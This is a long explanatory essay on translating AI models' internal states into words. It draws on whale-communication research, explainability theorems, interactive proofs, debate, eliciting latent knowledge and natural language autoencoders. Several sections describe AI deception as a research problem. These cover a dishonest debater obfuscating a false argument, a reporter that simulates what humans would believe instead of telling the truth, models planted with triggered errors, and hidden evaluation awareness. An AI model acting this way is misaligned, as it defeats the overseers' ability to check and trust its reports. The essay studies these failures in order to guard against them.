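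In their first mathematical model, each language is a network of things joined by facts, such as the fact that sharks eat salmon. The source language has r things and English has n, and a translator has to match each source thing to an English one. Let d be the average number of facts per thing. Let α measure how far the two languages agree about the facts, from near 0 for no relation to 1 for full agreement. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most a constant multiple of

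log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Collecting more recordings shrinks the term on the right but not the term on the left, which reflects ambiguities that would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose whales only ever communicated one thing about two kinds of squid, that whales eat them. Swapping the two names would then leave every sentence true, and researchers could not tell which was which from any number of recordings. If whales also communicated about how deep each squid lives and what else hunts it, the swap would produce false sentences. This is why a richer language, with a larger d, can be easier to translate. A richer language can also make up for a lack of common ground, but if α halves, d has to quadruple to keep the left-hand term the same.

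The other model assumes nothing about grammar. It relies on the fact that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are implausible in any language. A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible message into nonsense of this kind, which rules it out. Here α is the share of possible texts that are nonsense in both languages, |T| is roughly the number of messages in the source language, and log |Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify one translator among the candidates. The error is then at most a constant multiple of

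log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|))

So the translator has to be simple compared with the language it translates. Goldwasser and colleagues think this is realistic, because a system that writes believable text needs to know that calves nurse from their mothers, but a translator doesn't.

They tested both results in simulations with artificial languages, where matching nine source items to ten English ones allows over 3.6 million possible translators. Accuracy rose as the source language grew. But the guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The correct translator has to be among the candidates, no two messages can share a translation, and the prior must never rule out a correct translation. The results also ignore computing time, so they show that the recordings contain enough information to identify the right translator, but not that anyone could find it in practice.

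The theory allows for concepts that English lacks. Sperm whales navigate by echolocation, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the mermaid might have to translate some messages as "(something about echolocation)". This placeholder shows readers that something is missing, whereas the neuralese translator of Andreas and colleagues would have substituted the nearest human phrase without warning. But the placeholder is a correct translation under the theory, even though readers learn almost nothing from it. A translator that labelled a superhuman concept this way would meet the theory's standard without closing the comprehension gap.

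*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to check a translator using only its English output. The translator handles each turn of a conversation separately, and the evaluator compares the result in its original order with shuffled versions. Real translations should usually make more sense in the original order. If the translator is inventing each turn, its sentences may be fluent, but nothing makes them fit together. In trials on constructed languages and on human languages with little available text, the scores correlated highly with standard measures of translation quality.

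The test is weaker against consistent errors. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a translator that always writes "ocean basin" instead of "reef" in a story about sea turtles. The story still reads smoothly, but GPT-3 rated it about 1,000 times less likely than the correct version, presumably because its training text included the fact that turtles don't live in the deep ocean. Catching the mistake therefore depended on already knowing something about the subject. No such knowledge would exist for a superhuman concept, and a prior learned from human text might rate a familiar mistranslation as more likely than a strange but correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues also imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

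### Structure and meaning in animal sounds

Sperm whales communicate in codas, short sequences of clicks. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported what they called a phonetic alphabet. According to Infobae's *El mar habla* (2026), they analysed nearly 9,000 recordings and identified 156 distinct codas, which varied in rhythm, tempo, small adjustments of timing and the addition of extra clicks. The word "alphabet" overstates this finding, because it suggests that the pieces combine to spell words.

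Later work found structure in the sound of the clicks themselves. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,214 codas and found two main kinds. One kind has a single strong resonance below 10 kHz and the other has two, and the clicks within a coda are nearly always of the same kind. The researchers named them *a* and *i* after human vowels. They examined the codas' frequency content, which most researchers had ignored, because a neural network trained to imitate codas had picked up on it. They then measured the pattern themselves, much as the retina researchers did with the clues from their heat maps.

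*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two kinds of coda also behave somewhat like vowels in human languages. For example, *a*-codas are generally longer, while *i*-codas come in a short and a long form. But none of this shows what a coda means. The 2025 paper from Beguš and colleagues acknowledges that nobody has linked a coda to a thing or event, although researchers have good evidence that whales use coda types to signal which clan they belong to. Gizmodo's *Sperm Whales Speak With Their Own Unique Alphabet* quotes a similar admission from the 2026 study. According to the fuller copy of that article on SoylentNews, Beguš hopes to understand about 20 expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping.

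Structure alone doesn't show that whale codas convey information such as where squid are, because music also has rich, predictable structure and doesn't convey such information. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Music of the Deep*, a preprint by two independent researchers, used software to sort 1,952 codas into groups by sound and did the same with bars of recorded music. A coda was followed by another from its own group 44.1% of the time, compared with 41.7% for drum grooves and 40.9% for Bach violin works. Knowing the last two codas also predicted the next one better than knowing only the last. The groups themselves may not matter to whales. *Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) describes its groups as computational labels that nobody has verified as categories whales perceive.

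Linking signals to situations gets closer to their meaning but still leaves several interpretations possible. Baisas (2026) reported in Popular Science that sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby. The change could be a message about the ship, an attempt to be heard over the engine or a sign of stress.

Playing sounds back to animals can separate such explanations. Bottlenose dolphins each develop a signature whistle, and in 2013 the biologists Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played synthetic copies of these whistles to wild dolphins. The dolphins often called back when they heard a copy of their own whistle, but rarely when they heard a copy of another dolphin's. This is good evidence that the whistle works something like a name, and the experiment required no large AI model. DolphinGemma, a model that Google announced in 2025, learned from recordings of Atlantic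 spotted dolphins to predict the next sound in a sequence. Its predictions can reveal recurring patterns, but researchers would still need to find out how dolphins use them.

Models that cover many species have a similar limitation. NatureLM-audio, from the nonprofit Earth Species Project, was trained on human language and music as well as animal sounds. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Use AI To Decode Animal Communication*, the organisation's president says the model can correctly name species it has never heard. If so, it has learned something general about animal sounds, but it could do this without understanding what they mean, just as a person can recognise Portuguese without understanding it.

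Two-way communication would be stronger evidence. In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), the biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi describe three obstacles to it. The AI has to use the animal's own signals instead of training it to use new ones, and it has to do so in several contexts, because one successful alarm call is not a conversation. The animal also has to respond measurably, as it would to one of its own kind. A mechanical honeybee from the late 1980s overcame two of these obstacles. Real bees flew in the direction its dance indicated, but it could communicate only about the location of food. For whales, even producing the right sounds is hard. Sinha and Chavan found that 45 clips from WhAM, a model that generates artificial codas, differed measurably from natural ones, though their comparison could not show whether a whale would notice the difference.

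### Clever Hans and Nim Chimpsky

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of experts investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who knew the answer and what the horse could see. Hans was usually right if the questioner knew the answer and almost always wrong if not. He also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst discovered that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number, which was the horse's cue to stop.

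Something similar could happen with an AI translator. If it has access to the question the target model is working on, it can describe what any sensible system would be thinking about, without reading the target model's internal states. Pfungst's control would work here too. Researchers can hide the question and the expected answer from the translator and check whether its descriptions are still accurate. They can also secretly substitute internal states from an unrelated task, which should change the description if it is faithful.

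Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee that the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied in New York in the 1970s, learned about 125 signs and produced more than 19,000 combinations of them. The order of the signs was far from random, and Terrace at first took this as evidence that Nim was making sentences. He changed his mind after studying video recordings, which showed that Nim's teachers had often made some of the same signs just before Nim did. Terrace and colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1979 that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts, and that his longer sequences repeated signs without adding much information.

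The count of 19,000 was accurate, but it left out what the teachers had been doing. To judge a translator, researchers likewise need a record of all the input it received before it gave a description. The record should also include its failures, since a few impressive examples can mislead. Another chimpanzee, Washoe, once signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and some people thought she had invented a compound word. Terrace's group pointed out that she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

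Comparative psychologists guard against such overinterpretation with Morgan's Canon, which forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. For a translator, this means first asking whether the translator's fluency and general knowledge could have produced the description by themselves. Buckner warns that people can also be too strict, because they compare other minds with an idealised picture of their own. Psychologists have found that people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. A fair test would measure a translator against how well human experts actually explain their decisions.

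### What a state does and what it is like

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a complete physical account of a bat's echolocation would not tell us what echolocating is like for the bat. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* similarly argues that no AI algorithm can let people know what it is like to be another species.

A translator for AI systems can explain most of what people need to know without determining whether a system's internal states feel like anything to it. To predict or correct the system, people need to know which inputs produce a state and how that state affects the output. People often understand what an experience does without having had it. Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that some people who were born blind understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do.

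Schwartz also quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "If a lion could talk, we would not understand him". On a common reading, words get their meaning from shared activities, and people share too few activities with lions. The comparison fits language models poorly, because they learned their words from records of human activities. The danger with them is nearly the opposite, that people will hear familiar words and assume the thinking behind them is familiar too.

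### Which requirements the animal work tests

The animal research bears mainly on two of the four requirements for a translator: reading the target correctly and being open to checking. Whales are in some respects harder to read than AI systems. AI researchers can record every activation, run the same input as often as they like, and change an internal state to see what happens, which is a far more precise experiment than playing sounds to a whale at sea. Slow progress with whales is therefore weak evidence that reading an AI system will fail. The lesson about checking applies more directly. Poor fluency or coherence can expose some bad translations, but confirming a good one requires controls and interventions.

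The research is less relevant to expressing a foreign concept in human terms. The label "(Something about echolocation)" honestly marks a missing word, but so far the example involves only an imaginary mermaid. Even a complete translation of whale codas might contain no idea more advanced than our own, and then it would not show that people can put a superhuman concept into words.

Schwartz and Conitzer's analogies concern whether the recipient understands, but their recipients are animals, which cannot read, ask a question or follow a proof. A closer comparison would involve a stronger and a weaker party that share a language, where the weaker one can check some of the stronger one's claims.

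## Mathematical results on explaining to a weaker mind

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied exchanges between a strong party that knows an answer and a weak party that can ask questions and do simple calculations. Their results are exact, unlike comparisons with animals, but they apply to idealised versions of people and AI systems. Whether they apply to real ones depends largely on whether the assumptions hold.

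### What a short explanation has to leave out

An explanation that people can read has to be much shorter than a full description of a large neural network. To work out what is lost by shortening it, researchers use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list would reproduce it. A neural network's complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the network for every input.

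Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that people can use in place of the original. Let f be the network, g the explanation and K the complexity of each. Rao proves that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g gives a different output from f for at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If g always matched f, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

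Unlike Yampolskiy's counting argument, Rao's theorem applies to individual networks. But there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody knows how large K(f) is for a real network. The number of parameters gives only an upper limit, which could be far too high. The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input that nobody will ever use.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. They consider a system that gives each possible output y a probability Q(y | x) when the input is x. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate these probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Let |e| be the explanation's length in bits, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Leaving out some small terms, they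 prove that

−log Q(y | x) + |e| ≥ C(y | x)

A completely faithful explanation lets someone who has the inputs x reconstruct the system's probabilities, and about −log Q(y | x) more bits then let them identify the output y. The explanation and those bits together describe y, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest description of y given x. Few extra bits are needed when the system gives the right output a high probability. So if the right outputs are complicated even for someone who has the inputs, any completely faithful explanation of a system that performs well must be long.

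The inequality matters less when outputs are complicated only because many would do equally well. A system asked for a poem spreads its probability over a huge number of poems, so the −log Q term is large however good the system is. Suzuki and Wang show that this does not always account for the complexity, but they accept that measuring the remaining complexity for a real task is practically impossible. They recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

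Neither result accounts for how long a description takes to use, either. A chess endgame table, for example, has low Kolmogorov complexity, but that doesn't help a player choose a move. Suzuki and Wang therefore treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and leave calculation time to future work.

A rough calculation shows how much a translator might have to leave out when it describes an activation. Suppose the activation consists of 5,000 numbers stored in 8 bits each, or 40,000 bits in total. The translator writes 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits, so the whole text can carry at most about 8,300 bits. There are far more possible activations than possible texts, so many activations would have to share a description.

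Both figures are too high. Nearly all sequences of tokens are ungrammatical or make no sense, so a readable text carries much less than 8,300 bits. But the network probably never produces most of the activations that 40,000 bits could encode, so there is also less for the text to describe.

A translator with a large shortfall may still succeed, because what it omits may not matter for the question asked. Someone who wants to know whether the target model has detected a bug in a program needs only one bit. The rest of the activation might record the programming language or the tone of the user's request, and the translator can ignore both and still answer correctly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the general point that good explanations suit the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them.

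Rao's own work offers some support for this. Rao proves that an explanation that only has to hold for inputs near a particular case need not be less accurate, on average, than an equally complex one that has to hold for all inputs. Rao's definition of an explanation is also unusually demanding, because g has to give an output for every input. An ordinary explanation, like the bank's statement about an extra £3,000 of income, can leave out most inputs.

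The recipient still relies on the translator to choose what to leave out. A description that omitted the bug would read just as well as one that mentioned it.

### Being convinced without learning why

In an interactive proof, a strong party called the prover answers questions from a weak party called the verifier, who doesn't trust the prover. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other.

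A prover can show that two graphs have the same structure by giving the renaming. Showing that they differ is harder. Two graphs of 20 points allow more than two billion billion renamings, far too many for the verifier to try one by one. The verifier can do this instead:

1. Flip a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Rename its points at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph the scrambled copy came from.
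4. Repeat with a new coin flip.

If the graphs differ in structure, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they have the same structure, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so a cheating prover has to guess, however intelligent it is. It has a one in two chance of passing each round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds.

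The verifier ends up convinced that the graphs differ but doesn't learn why. It flipped the coin itself, so it already knew the correct reply in every round, and the replies revealed no feature, such as a loop of five points, that one graph has and the other lacks. It can't use the record to convince anyone else either, because a later reader might suspect that the verifier had told the prover the results of the coin flips.

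Pfungst's control, hiding the question from the translator, could take the same form. Researchers would flip a coin to choose one of two texts, run the target model on it, and give the translator only the resulting activation. If the translator identified the right text 20 times in a row, it would almost certainly be getting information from the activation, but its description of the target model's thinking could still be wrong.

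In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check through an interactive proof in polynomial time, meaning that the verifier's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Because the two classes are the same, a verifier can check answers that might take it longer than the age of the universe to find.

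The proof turns a long calculation into claims about polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Suppose the prover claims to know the total of a formula over every setting of 30 on–off switches, which is more than a billion cases. The two parties rewrite the formula as a polynomial, so that each switch can take values other than 0 and 1. The prover then sends a short polynomial that gives the total as a function of the first switch alone. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random value for the switch and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's result there.

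They do the same for each remaining switch. After 30 rounds, every switch has a value, and the verifier can evaluate the formula once without the prover's help. If the original total was false, the prover had to send a wrong polynomial to match it. Two different short polynomials agree at only a few points, so the random value chosen in each round almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. If the last claim is false, the verifier's evaluation won't match it.

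This is the best mathematical evidence that a large capability gap need not prevent checking. Its main limitation is that the question must be defined exactly, as it must for software that checks formal proofs. The algebra also fails if a step depends on human judgement, because nobody has a formula for that. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the method to some calculations that consult an outside source, such as a person or the web. Either the result must stay the same when a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong, or the source must behave like a simple polynomial. It is not clear that the question "Is this description of the model's thinking faithful?" fits either case.

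### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system so that a person could act as the verifier. Each system answers the question, then the two take turns making short statements. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards a system only for winning, which gives it a reason to expose the other's errors.

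One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a system called Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Asked to divide them up, she says that 95 are below 500 and 74 are above. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 73, so he challenges that figure. Alice then has to divide the upper half in the same way, and after about ten steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Each step halves the range, so a billion numbers would take only about 30 steps.

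Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two AI systems. Interactive proofs cover the same class of problems, but in a debate the judge doesn't need secret coin flips because the opposing system finds the errors. A judge who sees only one system's answer and its supporting evidence can settle the problems in NP, a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

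*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

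The judge in such a debate learns very little about why the answer is right. Irving and colleagues describe the full reason as a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, of which the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters play well, the outcome on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Increasing the problem's size from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would only double the reading. A person could therefore have excellent grounds for believing a translator's claim and still be unable to explain it.

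The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes at the final step. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They regard this as an empirical question, which experiments with weaker judges can help answer.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano identified a serious problem with debates of this kind, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that one part must be wrong but neither side can find out which.

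For example, suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten equal groups and claims, for each group, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to factor the number, and no one knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

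If Bob challenges a group at random, he will probably pick one that Alice has described correctly, and lose. The 2018 theorem assumes Bob has unlimited computing power, so he could factor the number, but a real AI system couldn't. A rule that Alice loses whenever the debate leaves any part unsettled would also make many honest debaters lose when their arguments are long but correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

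One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters' work grows in proportion to the argument's length, while the number of human judgements stays fixed. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in human-sized steps can be too long for an AI system to produce, even if there is a short version whose steps only another AI could judge. The most capable systems would probably run into this problem most often.

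Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, he no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

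Alice scores when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and scores more when the error is larger. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose she picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and then learns the truth. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. On average she gains nothing, so she can't profit from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

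Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't reliably tell them from the correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always achieve this on average, with computation comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can also win against any Bob if her argument meets two conditions.

One condition, *provability*, is that she knows the answer to every subclaim she uses. The other, *stability*, is that small errors about the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's must be at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any of its ten subclaims is wrong has a ρ of 10.

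The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each step, so it suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than long proofs in which every line must be correct. Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge couldn't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. Someone using the method to check a translator might reject a correct account of delicate reasoning, but would be less likely to accept a false one.

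Alice also has to use very few subclaims at a time. If she uses q of them at each step, the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. The current version, from July 2026, claims only to mitigate the problem of obfuscated arguments.

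*How to Avoid Debate* objects more generally that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Developers could make the systems equal by using two copies of the same model, but the copies would have the same blind spots, so neither could point out an error that both had missed.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Debate also fails if the judge can't be shown any evidence at the end. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A similar problem arises when the only evidence about an event is inside the target model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a system to report what it knows in such cases.

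"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, acts as a translator by reading the predictor's activations and answering people's questions. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor might forecast the resulting image correctly because it has predicted the theft, while a person watching the camera would see nothing wrong.

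Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds out what the predictor knows about the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that instead. Here are their answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
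|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can only train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer all of those questions correctly, so adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help. If a case with a photograph got into the training data, people would mark the direct translator's answer wrong, and training would favour the human simulator.

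*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into theorems. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. It calls a system robustly capable if it scores as highly as possible under the training objective in all circumstances, including ones that training never covered.

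Friedl and colleagues' results depend on how reliable the evaluators, the people or programs marking the answers, are. If the evaluators make mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every robustly capable system ends up giving the answers they would believe. If they are always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training can still produce a system that predicts their verdicts. In Friedl and colleagues' example, a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. It might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference would show only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

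The paper's title is stronger than its theorems justify. The theorems apply to training methods that treat all equally capable systems alike. When the evaluators make no mistakes in training, the theorems show only that a dishonest system is possible, not how likely it is. They don't rule out methods that look inside the system or favour one kind of reporter over another.

Christiano and colleagues considered many such methods and looked for a counterexample to each, meaning a plausible situation in which the method would still produce a human simulator. Using better evaluators might not solve the problem, even if AI assistants help them investigate. Training might teach the predictor things that even assisted people could not discover, and the reporter could learn to simulate those better-informed people.

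Developers could instead favour simple reporters, because a model of a human mind is complicated. This would fail if the predictor's picture of the world were so different from ours that translating it was even more complicated. Favouring fast reporters has a similar weakness, because searching a vast and unfamiliar model of the world might take longer than guessing what a person would think. Developers could also penalise reporters whose answers contradict each other, but a person fooled by the photograph can have consistent beliefs.

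*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of different quality and telling it each time how good the evaluation is. After training, people would ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were marking it. The model can learn more this way than from a single standard, because it is shown how the answers marked right change as evaluation improves. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so the model could still learn to satisfy only the best evaluator used there.

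Another approach is to look for the truth directly in a model's activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Knowledge can therefore be present and readable when a model's output is false. But the researchers had planted the errors and already knew the right answers, so the truth was the same as what a well-informed person would believe, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two the probes were detecting.

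The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the 2021 report, offered prizes for new ideas. In one competition, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. ARC has also published counterexamples to several later suggestions. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which matters a great deal if a single failure could be disastrous. It doesn't show that the method would usually fail, and ordinary engineering often relies on methods with known exceptions.

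According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. In the vault example, both the system and the people questioning it have the concept of a diamond, so the direct translator has a definite answer to give. If a system had no concept that matched the question, or if the answer involved a superhuman concept, it might be unclear what an honest answer would be.

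### Losses along a chain of translators

Suppose that a chain of translators has five links between the target model and the recipient, and that each link independently keeps 90% of the claims correct. The share that survives is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. This matters more when claims depend on each other. If a conclusion rests on ten claims, and each has a 59% chance of being correct independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is only about one in 200.

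The result depends heavily on the assumption that the links fail independently. If every link garbles the same difficult 10% of claims, 90% survive the whole chain, but only half survive if each link garbles a different 10%. Models with similar training probably fail on similar claims, so the true figure might be higher than 59%. The lost claims would then tend to be the hardest, which may be the ones people most need translated. Shared weaknesses also make errors harder to spot, because neighbouring models would make the same ones.

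Using more links with smaller gaps between them is safer only if the error rate per link falls faster than the number of links rises. Ten links that each garble 5% of claims do hardly better than five that each garble 10%. If halving the gap cut each link's error rate to a quarter, ten links would garble 2.5% each and deliver about 78% of claims correctly. We cannot tell from this arithmetic which case is more realistic.

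Checks between links can make a much larger difference. Suppose a checker compares the claims before and after each link, catches 80% of the errors and has them corrected. Each link then garbles only 2% of claims, and about 90% survive all five links. A checker that can spot errors but not correct them can at least delete the affected claims. The recipient still gets only 59% of the original claims in correct form, but roughly nine in ten of those that arrive are right. About a third of the claims never arrive, so the recipient would need to know that some are missing.

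These figures assume a reliable checker. The checker has to understand both versions of a claim, including the stronger model's, so checking is likely to be hardest near the target model. A checker that shares the translator's blind spots will catch fewer than 80% of the errors that matter.

The recipient can also test the final claims directly on the target model. If a claim implies that the model will refuse a certain request, anyone can make that request and see whether it does. If only 59% of claims were correct, ten chosen at random would all pass such a test only about once in 200 attempts, so even a small sample would expose a poor chain. But this works only for claims that people can test. If the system at the top of the chain is a human simulator, the recipient would still receive false claims about the things nobody can check, even if every link passed on its answers perfectly.

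## Experiments that turn a model's internal states into text

In the past two years, researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. These models, called verbalizers, are the closest thing yet to the proposed translator. They let researchers test whether training produces a direct translator, a human simulator or something in between. The best-known kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, introduced in May 2026.

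### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder squeezes its input into a smaller form and then tries to restore the original. In an NLA, the smaller form is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the procedure:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record the activation that one of its middle or later layers computes for one token.
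2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes an explanation.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and outputs an estimate of the activation.
4. Training compares the estimate with the original and adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, and the reconstructor as a copy cut off at the recorded layer. The target model itself never changes. Let h be the activation, z the explanation that the verbalizer writes from it, and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate. Training minimises the loss

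L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between the two lists of numbers, and E is the average over many activations and explanations.

The reconstructor learns from this error directly, as any network that predicts numbers would. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, so it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

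Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. In some early runs that started with an untrained verbalizer, the text degenerated into gibberish even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The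 warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from its starting style.

Opus 4.5 saw the snippets but no activations, so the verbalizer is first trained on guesses about what a sensible reader of the text would have in mind. These guesses are close to what a human simulator produces. Whether an NLA works as a translator depends on how far later training replaces them with descriptions based on the activation.

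### Set questions and lists of features

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained four of them, using about a million examples whose answers were known from the source text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end chip. By comparison, the main stage of NLA training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 such chips.

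Oracles are convenient when researchers already know what to ask. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", with the two options in both orders in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. Simple rephrasings also shifted scores by around 10% when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their own verbalizers into oracles. An oracle can also use details in the question to invent an explanation. When asked about a case involving electronic locks, one made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

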